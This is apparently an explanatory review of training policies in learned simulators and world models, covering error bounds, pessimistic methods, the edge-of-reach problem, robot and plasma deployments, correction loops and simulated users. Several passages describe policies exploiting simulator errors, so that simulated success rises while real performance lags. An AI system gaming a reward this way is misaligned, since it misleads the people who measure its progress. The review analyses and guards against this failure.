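Longer horizons require a much more accurate simulator. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so extending the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101 requires a one-step error a hundred times smaller. For 180 daily steps (about six months), the error would have to be around 0.00003. A tolerance of 1 is strict when values run up to 180. Allowing the same 9% as before raises the limit on one-step error to about 0.0006, but the simulator still has to stay within that limit in every state and for every action.

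Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. The paper gives two small examples of exploitable simulators, both with a discount factor of 0.9. On a scale of 0 to 10, the formula could rule out only reversals larger than 8.79 in the first and 8.52 in the second. The largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

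## Training methods that allow for simulator error

Since 2020, most researchers who trained policies in learned simulators have used *pessimism* to guard against model exploitation. They lowered the predicted value of actions for which the simulator's predictions were uncertain, so a policy gained less by moving into situations the records barely cover.

Suppose an ensemble predicts a value of 0.70 for action A and 0.90 for action B, and its networks' predictions have a spread of 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B. B has the higher average, but if the company subtracts twice the spread, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.60, so the company chooses A. Assuming A is worth its predicted 0.70, that is the right choice if B is really worth 0.60, but the company loses 0.20 in value if B is worth the predicted 0.90. The company would choose A with any multiple of the spread above about 1.54, and it can't tell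 from the predictions alone which multiple is right.

### MOPO and its guarantee

Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced one of the first methods of this kind, MOPO, in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of networks to the logged data.
2. Pick recorded states at random and run the current policy from each one in the simulator, typically for one to five steps.
3. Replace each simulated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the simulator's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
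4. Train the policy and its value function on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, then return to step 2 with the improved policy.

Apart from the penalty, this is the branched-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, without their continuing supply of new data from the real system.

MOPO's guarantee follows from the reasoning behind the simulation lemma. Assume again that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator predicts them correctly. Assume also that in every state and for every action, $u$ is at least as large as the total variation distance between the real and simulated next states. An error of that size at one step can change a policy's value by at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ therefore subtracts at least as much as the error could have added, and the penalised simulator never scores a policy above its real value. It can score a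 policy too low, but by no more than twice the total penalty. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised score then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)\big]$$

where $J$ is real value and $U(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ that policy $\pi$ accumulates in the simulator.

For example, suppose the old ranking has a real value of 60 and a total penalty of only 2, because the logs cover it well. A bolder ranking is worth 80 but has a penalty of 15. The old ranking guarantees that the trained policy is worth at least $60 - 4 = 56$, which is higher than the bolder ranking's guarantee of $80 - 30 = 50$. The company is protected against doing much worse than it does now, but training may not find the better ranking.

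All of this depends on $u$ bounding the simulator's error, and nobody can compute such a bound from logged data alone. In the earlier drug example, where the records left out severity, a penalty based on ensemble disagreement would be close to zero despite the simulator's error.

In practice, MOPO sets $u$ to the largest amount of random variation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). This is a rough substitute for the simulator's actual error. It is high for a coin toss, even if the simulator has the odds right, and low for a prediction that is confidently wrong. The theoretical $\lambda$ is also too severe to use. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 99, so a one-step error of just 0.01 would cancel almost the entire reward. Researchers therefore adjust $\lambda$ until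 the results look good. Sims and colleagues tried values from 1 to 200 when they ran MOPO with simulators of varying accuracy.

### MOReL, COMBO and RAMBO

MOReL, also from 2020, ends a rollout when the networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The final state carries a large penalty and no further rewards, so the policy learns to stay where the predictions agree. Ni and colleagues point out that this harsher rule lets MOReL run rollouts of up to 500 steps, because the networks never have to predict what follows an uncertain step.

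COMBO (2021) allows for simulator error without estimating uncertainty. While training the value function, it lowers the estimated value of actions in simulated rollouts and raises that of recorded ones. The policy then chooses an unfamiliar action only if that action looks considerably better than a recorded one.

RAMBO (2022) trains the simulator against the policy. It alternates between improving the policy in the simulator and altering the simulator to reduce the policy's value, while keeping the simulator accurate on the logged data. The simulator can therefore change little where many records agree, but elsewhere it becomes about as unfavourable to the policy as it can while still fitting the records.

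Researchers usually compare such methods on D4RL, a collection of logged data from simulated robots, where a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert policy. In results compiled by Ni and colleagues for 12 of its datasets, MOPO averages 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8. The ranking varies by dataset. On data from a half-trained policy for the one-legged Hopper, COMBO scores 97.2 and MOPO 62.8, but on similar data for HalfCheetah, a running robot, MOPO scores 73.0 and COMBO 54.2. Later methods have improved on all three, with VIPO achieving the highest average in the comparison, 83.6.

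### Failure with a perfect simulator

Sims and colleagues tested whether these methods work best with a perfect simulator, as they would if simulator error were the only problem. The benchmark robots are simulated in a physics engine, so the researchers could replace the learned simulator with the exact one and change nothing else. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO and similar methods fall to zero and the methods all become the same procedure.

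The table gives the scores of MOBILE, a strong successor to MOPO, with a learned simulator and with the exact one. The last column gives the scores of RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" data from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" data partly from an expert.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
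|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

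With the exact simulator, MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell by about a third on a sixth. HalfCheetah scores were mostly unaffected, so the paper's summary, "completely fail", is too strong.

The cause is the way the value function learns from short rollouts. After each simulated step from state $s$ to state $s'$, training updates its estimate $Q$ of total future reward:

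$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would choose in $s'$. The step uses the estimate for the state where it ends to correct the estimate for the state where it starts.

Suppose the state includes how many days in a row a service has shown a user sensational videos. The old ranking never showed any, so every recorded state has a count of 0. Rollouts last five days. A new policy can raise the count by one each day, so the count reaches 5 only at the end of a rollout. Training repeatedly corrects its value estimates for counts of 0 to 4. It never corrects the estimate for 5, because no rollout continues from there, but it uses that estimate to calculate the value of a count of 4.

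The value at a count of 5 is thus whatever the network happens to output. If it is 60 too high and the discount factor is 0.95, the estimate for a count of 4 becomes 57 too high, and the estimate for a count of 0 becomes 46 too high. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it now chooses those that lead to a count of 5. An estimate that was too low would do less harm, because the policy would avoid that count. Raising the estimates for counts of 0 to 4 can also raise the estimate for 5, since one network produces them all, in which case the estimates keep growing.

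Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if a rollout can reach it at the last step but no policy can reach it earlier. Longer training and more simulated data do not help, because every rollout still stops the same number of steps from the records.

Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers ran a learned simulator without any penalty, the estimated values passed ten billion. Values that high would require rewards of around 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards averaged about 4 and matched the real ones, so the policy was not collecting false rewards from a faulty simulator. The second test used a point moving on a plane under exactly known rules, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began to move toward edge-of-reach states, and finally moved without regard to reward. Supplying the correct values only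 at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked partly by accident. A simulator is usually most uncertain far from the records, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so a penalty on uncertainty made the policy less likely to go there. MOPO's penalty had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the uncertainty of the value estimates on three datasets, which fits this account but does not rule out other causes. The finding also applies less to MOReL, which uses very long rollouts, and to COMBO, which lowers value estimates even when the simulator is certain.

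RAVL moves the pessimism from the simulator to the value function. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^{n}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i} Q^{i}(s',a')$$

RAVL's networks give similar estimates for states where they have been corrected many times. Their estimates vary widely at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest is unlikely to be a gross overestimate. With the exact simulator, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on every dataset in the table. With learned simulators, it averaged 77.3 over the 12 D4RL datasets, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0.

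These simulators are very accurate over short rollouts, but Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a method may need to guard against both problems where simulators are less accurate. RAVL also cannot supply a missing outcome. If users leave in month six and no rollout or record extends that far, taking the lowest of ten estimates gives a more cautious result but adds no information about who leaves.

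### Training one policy for many plausible simulators

Pessimistic training treats unfamiliar actions as bad, so when the recorded behaviour was poor, it steers the policy away from better actions that nobody tried. Ni and colleagues' method, Neubay, takes a Bayesian approach. It treats each network in an ensemble as a plausible version of the real system and trains a single policy to maximise average reward across all of them. The policy has a memory, so during use it can infer from what happens which version it is facing and adjust.

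They illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The records cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic policy never tries the second. The Bayesian policy tries it briefly, then stays with whichever machine seems better. This policy loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a great deal if that machine is better.

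Neubay applies the idea to robots by fitting 100 networks and using a single one throughout each rollout, so that the policy faces a consistent system whose behavior it can infer. It applies no penalty and relies on long rollouts to keep the value estimates under control. After $H$ simulated steps, the estimate for the final state has a weight of $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but less than 0.01 after 500, so an unfounded estimate at the end of a long rollout has little effect.

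Ni and colleagues stop a rollout when disagreement reaches a set threshold. When they lowered that threshold from the highest disagreement found in the records to the 90th percentile, rollouts became much shorter, value estimates rose sharply, and the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

Across 33 datasets, Neubay achieved the best average score on seven, and three of those leads were statistically significant. The results depend on the data:

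| Type of data | Datasets | Neubay among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism is the safer choice where the records show little besides competent behaviour. For example, adding a penalty raised Neubay's score on the medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. Neubay also averaged less than the best pessimistic method on each of the four groups of tasks. The gap is small for walking and running (80.1 against 83.6) but large for AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze (28.8 against 64.9). However, penalties lowered Neubay's AntMaze score even further, so pessimism alone does not explain the difference.

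Neubay's advantage on poor data is relevant to a company whose old ranking was mediocre. But the robot policies receive the result of each movement immediately, whereas a ranking policy's results are delayed.

### When feedback during use arrives late

Suppose a service makes 100 decisions between an old option that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Always choosing the old option gives 50 successes on average. An adaptive policy tries the new option ten times, uses the old one until all ten results are in, and then picks the better of the two. If ten results are enough to tell them apart, the expected numbers of successes are:

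| When each result arrives | New option is good | New option is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 80 | 47 | 63.5 |
| 60 decisions later | 62 | 47 | 54.5 |
| After the last decision | 53 | 47 | 50 |

The advantage comes entirely from acting on the results, and it has disappeared by the last row. Ni and colleagues did not test delayed feedback, but their closest experiment removed the policy's memory, so it could use only the current state. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on a similar benchmark called NeoRL, and fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on the AntMaze tasks where the full method had any success. Much of Neubay's performance outside the maze therefore doesn't require remembering earlier results. This is encouraging for settings where feedback is delayed, but the robot in this experiment still saw the result of its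 last movement at every step.

When outcomes are slow, a policy can still adapt partly by using early signals. A sepsis policy could learn within hours how a patient's blood pressure responds to fluid and adjust the next dose, but it could not adapt to lung damage that appears a week later.

Without useful feedback, a Bayesian policy picks the action with the highest average prediction. In the opening example, it would choose B, at 0.90, over A. That choice is sound if the ensemble contains every plausible version of the real system in the right proportions. But networks fitted to the same records only crudely approximate such an ensemble, and they all miss whatever the records leave out. When nobody will see a decision's result for years, the case for pessimism is therefore stronger than the robot benchmarks suggest.

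### Choosing the settings without real trials

All these methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the length of a rollout. Ni and colleagues chose two of Neubay's settings separately for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice and say that the methods they compare with were tuned the same way. Training uses only logged data, but the published score comes from the settings that did best in what were effectively real trials.

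The settings can determine whether a method works at all. The penalty that nearly doubled Neubay's score on the medium Hopper data also helped on two other datasets, but each of the three needed a different strength. Sims and colleagues searched over four settings for RAVL, with 24 possible combinations. Testing 24 policies on a benchmark takes computing time, but a company with a six-month outcome would have to run 24 rankings side by side on real users for six months, and a hospital would have to try 24 treatment policies on patients. A benchmark score therefore overstates what a user could expect from the same method without real trials.

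*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that use logged data to choose an algorithm's settings. SOReL trains a policy across an ensemble, much as Neubay does, and also estimates how much reward the policy will get. TOReL chooses settings for other algorithms.

SOReL begins with the settings of the simulator. It looks for those that minimise the *posterior information loss*, which for a single predicted variable is

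$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\bar\mu-\mu^{*})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ out of $M$, $\bar\mu$ is their average, $\mu^{*}$ is the true expected outcome, and $\sigma$ is the predicted amount of random variation. The first term measures the ensemble's error, and the second measures how much its networks' predictions differ. SOReL searches for settings that make both terms small and roughly equal.

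Suppose a patient's expected blood pressure is 72 and three networks predict 65, 66 and 67. The squared error of their average is 36, but their variance is only 0.7, so they agree far more closely than their accuracy justifies. If they had predicted 58, 66 and 74, the squared error would be the same, but the variance of 43 would indicate that the average could be that far off. One patient is too little evidence to judge the networks, so SOReL compares squared error and variance over the whole dataset.

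Once the simulators are fixed, SOReL tries different settings for training the policy. It runs each resulting policy in all the simulators and keeps the one with the highest median return. That median is also its estimate of the policy's real value, and the range of returns indicates how reliable the estimate is. Fixing the simulators first is a useful safeguard because SOReL judges them on their predictions and so doesn't favor those that overestimate the policy's return. Choosing the temperature by simulated score in the Doom experiment would have favored such simulators.

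Fellows and colleagues prove that the information loss sets an upper bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one, but the bound is loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 0.001 allows a shortfall of up to 62% of the range of possible values. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10% requires a loss of about 0.000025. The proof also relies on the loss in the situations that policies lead to, including those reached by the least favourable policy, whereas SOReL estimates the error term on the logged data. The networks may disagree more in unfamiliar situations, which would be a warning, but their disagreement would not reveal factors missing from the records.

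Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL in five simulated environments and compared its value estimates with those of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from logs. On a version of HalfCheetah, the average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, counting only the cases where SOReL's two terms were well matched. On Hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. When data were scarce, SOReL tended to underestimate, which is safer than overestimating. These are good results, but the researchers collected the data themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour. Logs from a single old ranking system or a single hospital cover a much narrower range.

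TOReL applies the same procedure to algorithms including MOPO and MOReL. It uses the predicted returns only to rank the settings, because they are not expected to be accurate for these algorithms. On 18 of 28 tasks, predicted and real returns were positively correlated, and the correlation was strong and statistically significant. A method that tunes by real trials needed between 5,000 and 36,000 additional interactions to match TOReL on four tasks, and on a fifth it did not match TOReL within its budget. Most comparisons use single training runs, because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too much compute.

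Fellows and colleagues could identify the other ten tasks because they had the real returns. A company with no real trials that used TOReL to choose settings for a six-month outcome would not know whether its task was like those ten.

### Reducing the reward for implausible video

Penalties based on the simulator's uncertainty are harder to apply to video models, which are often too large to train as an ensemble. *HaWMPO* instead trains a separate network to estimate how far each segment of generated video departs from reality. The researchers call these departures hallucinations.

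To train this judge, they had a video world model generate eight-frame segments from recorded robot movements. They measured how well each segment matched the real footage in visual content, depth and motion, and also measured the image quality of the generated frames. The segment's hallucination score was 1 minus the average of these four measures. They trained the judge to predict that score from the generated frames, the robot's movements and two reference images, so it can assess new segments without real footage.

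During training of the policy, the reward $R$ for a segment with score $H$ becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With $H = 0.6$, an apparent success worth 1 counts as 0.82 when $\alpha = 0.3$ and as 0.4 when $\alpha = 1$. A failed segment still earns 0, so the rule only reduces the reward for successes that look suspicious.

In a small test, people labelled 18 of 50 generated segments as hallucinated, and the judge's scores separated these from the other 32 with an AUC of 0.94. Image quality alone had an AUC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so sharp, attractive frames were not a sign of a correct prediction.

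The effect on the policies was smaller. The baseline was a version of *WoVR* that used the same world model without the penalty and without *WoVR*'s procedure for updating that model during training. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, average success was 60.9% for the baseline and 63.7% with the penalty. Most of the gain came from the tasks on spatial arrangement, where success rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. On the tasks that test different goals, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, though setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised it to 66.2%. Finding this better setting required measuring success in LIBERO itself, so this method was also tuned on the environment it was meant to avoid using.

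They also tested each policy on a real humanoid robot, with 20 trials of putting a tissue in a box and 20 of placing headphones on a stand. The policy trained with the penalty succeeded 32 times, the baseline 29 times, and the original policy, with no training in the simulator, 27 times. With only 40 trials per policy, these differences could easily be due to chance.

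## Results on real systems and correction with new data

Since at least 2018, researchers have trained policies in learned simulators and then used those policies on real machines and services, and most report improvements. But in nearly all of these systems, researchers can see within seconds or hours whether a policy works, so they can correct the simulator with new trials. Correction is much harder when an outcome takes months.

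### A shopping site, power plants and a fusion machine

*Virtual-Taobao* (2018) describes a project to improve product search on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The team, which included Alibaba researchers, fitted a simulator of customers to hundreds of millions of customer records. They used adversarial imitation, in which one network generates behaviour and another is trained to distinguish it from the real records. They then trained search policies in the simulator. To guard against over-fitting to the simulator, they discouraged the policies from choosing unusually large action values.

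On the live site, these policies performed significantly better than ones trained by conventional supervised learning. In this company-run test, the new policies introduced reinforcement learning and a simulator together, so the result supports the combination but doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the simulator's accuracy.

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar method to coal-fired power stations. They fitted a simulator of combustion to a plant's historical operating data and trained a control policy in it without experimenting on the plant. As a safeguard, the policy had to raise efficiency while staying within set constraints. Four large plants in China have used the system, and Zhan and colleagues report that it improved combustion efficiency in real tests. The project was also company-run, since several of the researchers worked for the technology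 company JD.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to steer plasma away from tearing instabilities. They trained it in a learned model of the plasma, then used it on DIII-D, an American tokamak. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and a tearing instability disturbs those fields and can end the experiment.

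In all three projects, outcomes arrived quickly. A plasma experiment lasts seconds, a boiler responds within hours at most, and a shopper often buys something or leaves the same day. The projects are evidence that a simulator fitted to past records can produce a useful policy, but they don't test whether such a simulator can predict an outcome six months away.

### How WoVR trains and corrects

The most detailed recent evidence comes from robotics. Hou and colleagues describe how researchers first used world models to check or rank a robot's possible actions, then began training policies inside them, and now sometimes improve the policy and the model together. *WoVR* improves both. It starts with a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The policy has learned by imitating demonstrations, and it often fails. Training then proceeds as follows:

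1. Run the starting policy on a suite of ten related tasks and record 1,500 attempts, including the failures.
2. Train a video world model on the recordings. The model predicts the next frames from the arm's movements. To reduce drift, it always receives the first frame of the attempt as well as the most recent ones.
3. Start some simulated attempts at the beginning of the task and others shortly before the point where the starting policy usually fails. The researchers choose one such point for each task. A rollout that starts there only has to predict the decisive moments, so it has less time to accumulate errors.
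4. Train the policy in the simulator. The world model generates a group of attempts from the same starting point, a small image classifier judges which ones succeed, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.
5. Run the improved policy outside the simulator and record 1,000 new attempts.
6. Retrain the world model with the new recordings and continue training the policy in it.

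The researchers also tried a large vision-language model as the judge in step 4. It scored partial progress, which sped up early learning, but the final success rates were similar and rollouts took about three times as long.

### Results on a simulated benchmark

The main experiment used LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks that run in a physics simulator, so the "real" attempts in steps 1 and 5 were also simulated. The experiment tested how well a simulator learned from video can substitute for one that programmers wrote by hand.

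Every method was allowed 2,500 attempts per suite, and the starting policy had learned from one demonstration of each task. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains policies in a video world model but doesn't update the model during training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
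| Direct training on the attempts | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WoVR raised average success by 29 points, compared with 4 for direct training. It was the only method that helped much on the Long suite, where each task has several parts, although it still failed nearly two-thirds of the time on that suite. The gains were smaller when the starting policy had learned from the full set of demonstrations. In that case, WoVR raised average success from 88.1% to 96.0%, while direct training reached 89.7% and WMPO reached 92.4%.

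The comparison with direct training is slightly biased in the simulator's favor. The direct method learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so 2,500 attempts are too few for it to make much progress. The researchers consider methods that reuse old attempts prone to instability, which may be right, but they did not include one in the comparison.

*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, also tests direct training without such a limit. On two tasks from RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, the starting policy succeeded in about 72% of attempts from random starting positions. Direct training with a matched budget reached 74%, training in the learned simulator reached 93%, and direct training with no budget limit reached 97%. The learned simulator's advantage is that it needs fewer trials, but training on the real system still gives a better policy when trials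 are cheap and quick.

### How much the correction adds

To measure the effect of steps 5 and 6, the WoVR researchers compared several versions on the Spatial and Object suites:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0 |
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, then 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5 |

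Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7. The improved policy's attempts were more useful because they covered movements that it had begun to make and that the original recordings mostly lacked.

However, training in the uncorrected simulator accounted for 25.8 of the 32.5 points gained. This suggests that a simulator fitted only to old records can still be worth using where correction is slow.

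The training curves give reason for more caution, because before the correction, success in the world model could keep rising while success outside it lagged behind. The two agreed better after the researchers retrained the model. They could see the gap only because they were also testing the policy outside the world model, since the rising curve inside it looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting the world model's errors.

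### Results on real robots

WoVR also tested policies on two physical robot arms, with 30 trials of each task. The Franka Panda, a precise arm, had to put a banana on a plate, put bread in a toaster and open a drawer. Its average success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. The AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, had to fold a towel, put a cube in a box, and put a tomato in a box and close the lid. Its success rate rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, while WMPO reached 18.9%.

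The Franka improved from 46 successes in 90 trials to 72, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the Piper, which improved from 14 successes to 26, is weaker. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the gains, because the researchers picked the starting policy from several versions by its score in real trials, and that score was probably somewhat lucky.

The researchers skipped steps 5 and 6 on the physical robots to save time, so these results don't test the correction loop. Instead, they varied the original data by recording attempts from versions of the starting policy saved at different stages of its training. The physical trials are therefore evidence that policies transfer to real robots, but WoVR's evidence for correction comes from a physics simulator. The humanoid project described earlier did correct its simulator with recordings from a real robot,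 but it didn't measure how much this helped.

The follow-up used a pair of robot arms and a single policy for six tasks, including standing a bottle upright and stacking cups. The researchers recorded 120 real attempts at each task, trained the world model on them, and collected no more real data during training. The average success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, and every task improved. Each task had only 20 trials per policy, so the average is more reliable than the results for individual tasks.

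They also trained a policy for a longer job, packing a phone in a box, which has four stages and takes about 70 seconds. The starting policy completed it in 30% of trials. Simulating the whole job from the beginning raised this to 50%, or 55% when the policy also earned a reward for completing each stage. The best version reached 75%. It started simulated attempts at the beginning of each stage, using recorded images, and practised all four stages equally.

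Another version used the same simulator and also started from recorded images of each stage, but practised each stage only as often as full simulated attempts reached it. The final stage got less practice, and the policy completed the whole job in only 20% of trials, worse than before training. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the difference between 4 successes and 15 is too large to attribute to chance. Training in a good simulator can evidently still produce a bad policy if it concentrates on the wrong situations.

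### Learning from simulated successes

A simpler way to use a simulator is to generate many possible movements, keep the ones with the best predicted results, and train the policy to imitate them. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* for five tasks, including pouring coffee beans and putting a towel in a basket. As a safeguard, they kept a movement only if its predicted result exceeded, by a set margin, what the policy could normally expect from the same position.

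Jain and colleagues report that real-world success improved by 38% "without any real-world interaction". That phrase applies only to generating the training data. The researchers had already fine-tuned the world model on just 250 real attempts by the same robot, 50 for each task.

A policy trained on simulated movements came within 4% of one trained on the same number of real movements. Training on both sets improved results by 11% over real data alone, but the combined set was twice as large, so some of that gain may come from having more examples. On the bean-pouring task, increasing the simulated set from 1,000 to 5,000 movements eventually gave better results than the 1,000 real ones. Simulated movements take only computing time to produce, so being able to add more of them is a practical advantage even if each one is slightly less useful than a real one.

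The method relies on the model that scores the results. Jain and colleagues found that their scoring model sometimes failed to tell an accurately placed marker from a poorly placed one, so they raised the margin to keep out weak examples.

Testing only on a fixed set of starting positions can also greatly overstate an improvement. WoVR+ reports a test of imitation on one RoboTwin task, using a mixture of real and simulated successes. The success rate rose from 71% to 91% on a fixed set of 100 starting positions, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% on random ones.

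In another experiment, Jain and colleagues used the same world model to help choose the robot's movements as it worked. The model simulated four possible next movements and the robot made the most promising one, which raised average success by about 14%. This gain was smaller than the gain from training on simulated data, partly because simulating more than one short sequence of movements ahead would have made the robot wait too long.

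### Correction rounds per week and per year

Figures from these projects give a rough idea of how quickly a robotics team could repeat the correction loop. WoVR used 360 attempts of at most 16 seconds each for its three Franka tasks. If each attempt took a minute, including resetting the objects, all 360 would take six hours. Fine-tuning WEAVER's world model also took six hours. In the phone-packing project, each policy update took about 28 minutes, so 50 updates would take about a day. One round of the loop would then take about 36 hours, and a team could complete four in a week.

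When an outcome takes six months to observe, a company can complete two rounds a year. The same 30 hours of computing would add less than 1% to each round, so faster computers would make almost no difference. A platform can test a new ranking on a million people at once and collect far more data per round than any robotics team, but it still has to wait six months to see who stays.

A large amount of data from the old ranking is a poor substitute for those rounds. In the WoVR experiment, data from the improved policy was about four times as useful as the same amount of extra data from the starting policy. The ratio may well differ for an online service.

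The company could launch a new version every month instead of waiting for each six-month result. After the first six months, it would receive a result every month. But the January version's result arrives in July, after five more versions have launched without it. The July version is the first that can use that result, and its own result arrives the following January, so each chain of corrections still advances only twice a year. Staggered launches are useful for comparing several ideas at once, but if all the versions share a fault that appears in month five, six groups of users will have received a faulty version before the company finds out.

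### What early results can correct

A simulator that predicts six months ahead usually does so in many short steps, and the company can check the early steps almost immediately. Suppose the simulator predicts that 1% of the remaining users will leave each week under the new ranking. After 26 weeks, about 77% of users ($0.99^{26}$) would remain.

If the true rate is 2% from the start, only 59% of users will remain after six months. The company can discover this in the first week, when 2,000 of every 100,000 users leave instead of the predicted 1,000. It can then retrain the simulator on that week's data and get a much better six-month prediction without waiting six months. Because the simulator applies the same weekly step repeatedly, correcting that step also corrects the six-month prediction.

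Now suppose that 1% leave each week for the first eight weeks, after which users begin to lose trust in the service and the rate rises to 2%. The true figure at six months is

$$0.99^{8} \times 0.98^{18} \approx 0.64$$

The simulator is 13 points too optimistic, but its predictions for the first eight weeks are exactly right. Retraining on those weeks would not correct the error, and the company might become more confident in the simulator because it had passed eight checks. If the state included a measure of trust, such as a weekly survey, the company might see trust falling before people left. The company would still need older records to estimate how a loss of trust affects retention.

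In the phone-packing experiment, the simulator increasingly overestimated success in the later stages when it ran from the beginning of the job. Its estimates were closer to the real results when it started each stage from recorded images. The researchers had these images because every 70-second attempt that got far enough gave them new recordings of the later stages. A company that launched a new ranking last month has no records of users in their fifth month with it. It could start the simulation from users who have spent five months with the old ranking, but their records would not reflect any loss of trust that the new ranking may cause.

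## Simulated people as substitutes for users and respondents

A company that has no records of how people react to something new can ask a language model to play those people. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can produce a plausible reaction to almost any message, question or product. Researchers have recently begun to check how closely these simulated reactions match real ones, and whether systems trained on them work better for real users.

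### How a language model stands in for a person

The simplest method is to tell the model to play a role, such as an airline customer who wants to cancel a flight and writes short messages. This requires no data about real customers. Another method is to give the model a profile of a particular person, such as survey answers or an interview transcript, and ask it to answer as that person would. A developer can also train the model further on real users' messages to produce the user's side of a conversation. This last method is closest to the learned simulators in earlier sections because it fits the model to records of what people did.

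Simulated people are used for different tasks. A simulated conversation partner must respond to each new message, so it replaces the real system and supplies the next state. A simulated judge rates a finished conversation or product, and its rating can serve as the reward. A simulated survey respondent answers a fixed question, usually with no further steps. A model may do one of these tasks well and another badly. For instance, it might correctly predict what share of customers would choose a refund, but write far more politely than real customers when simulating one in conversation.

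### Training an assistant with simulated users

The clearest evidence on training comes from an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to.

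The material came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, another language model summarised what the user wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulated user received this goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages. After at most five turns, two more language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward.

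Suh and colleagues built four simulated users from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three played the role of a user. One had only an instruction and the goal, another opened with a real user's first message, and the third had a personality description such as "Be Impatient". The researchers trained the fourth on the user messages in WildChat.

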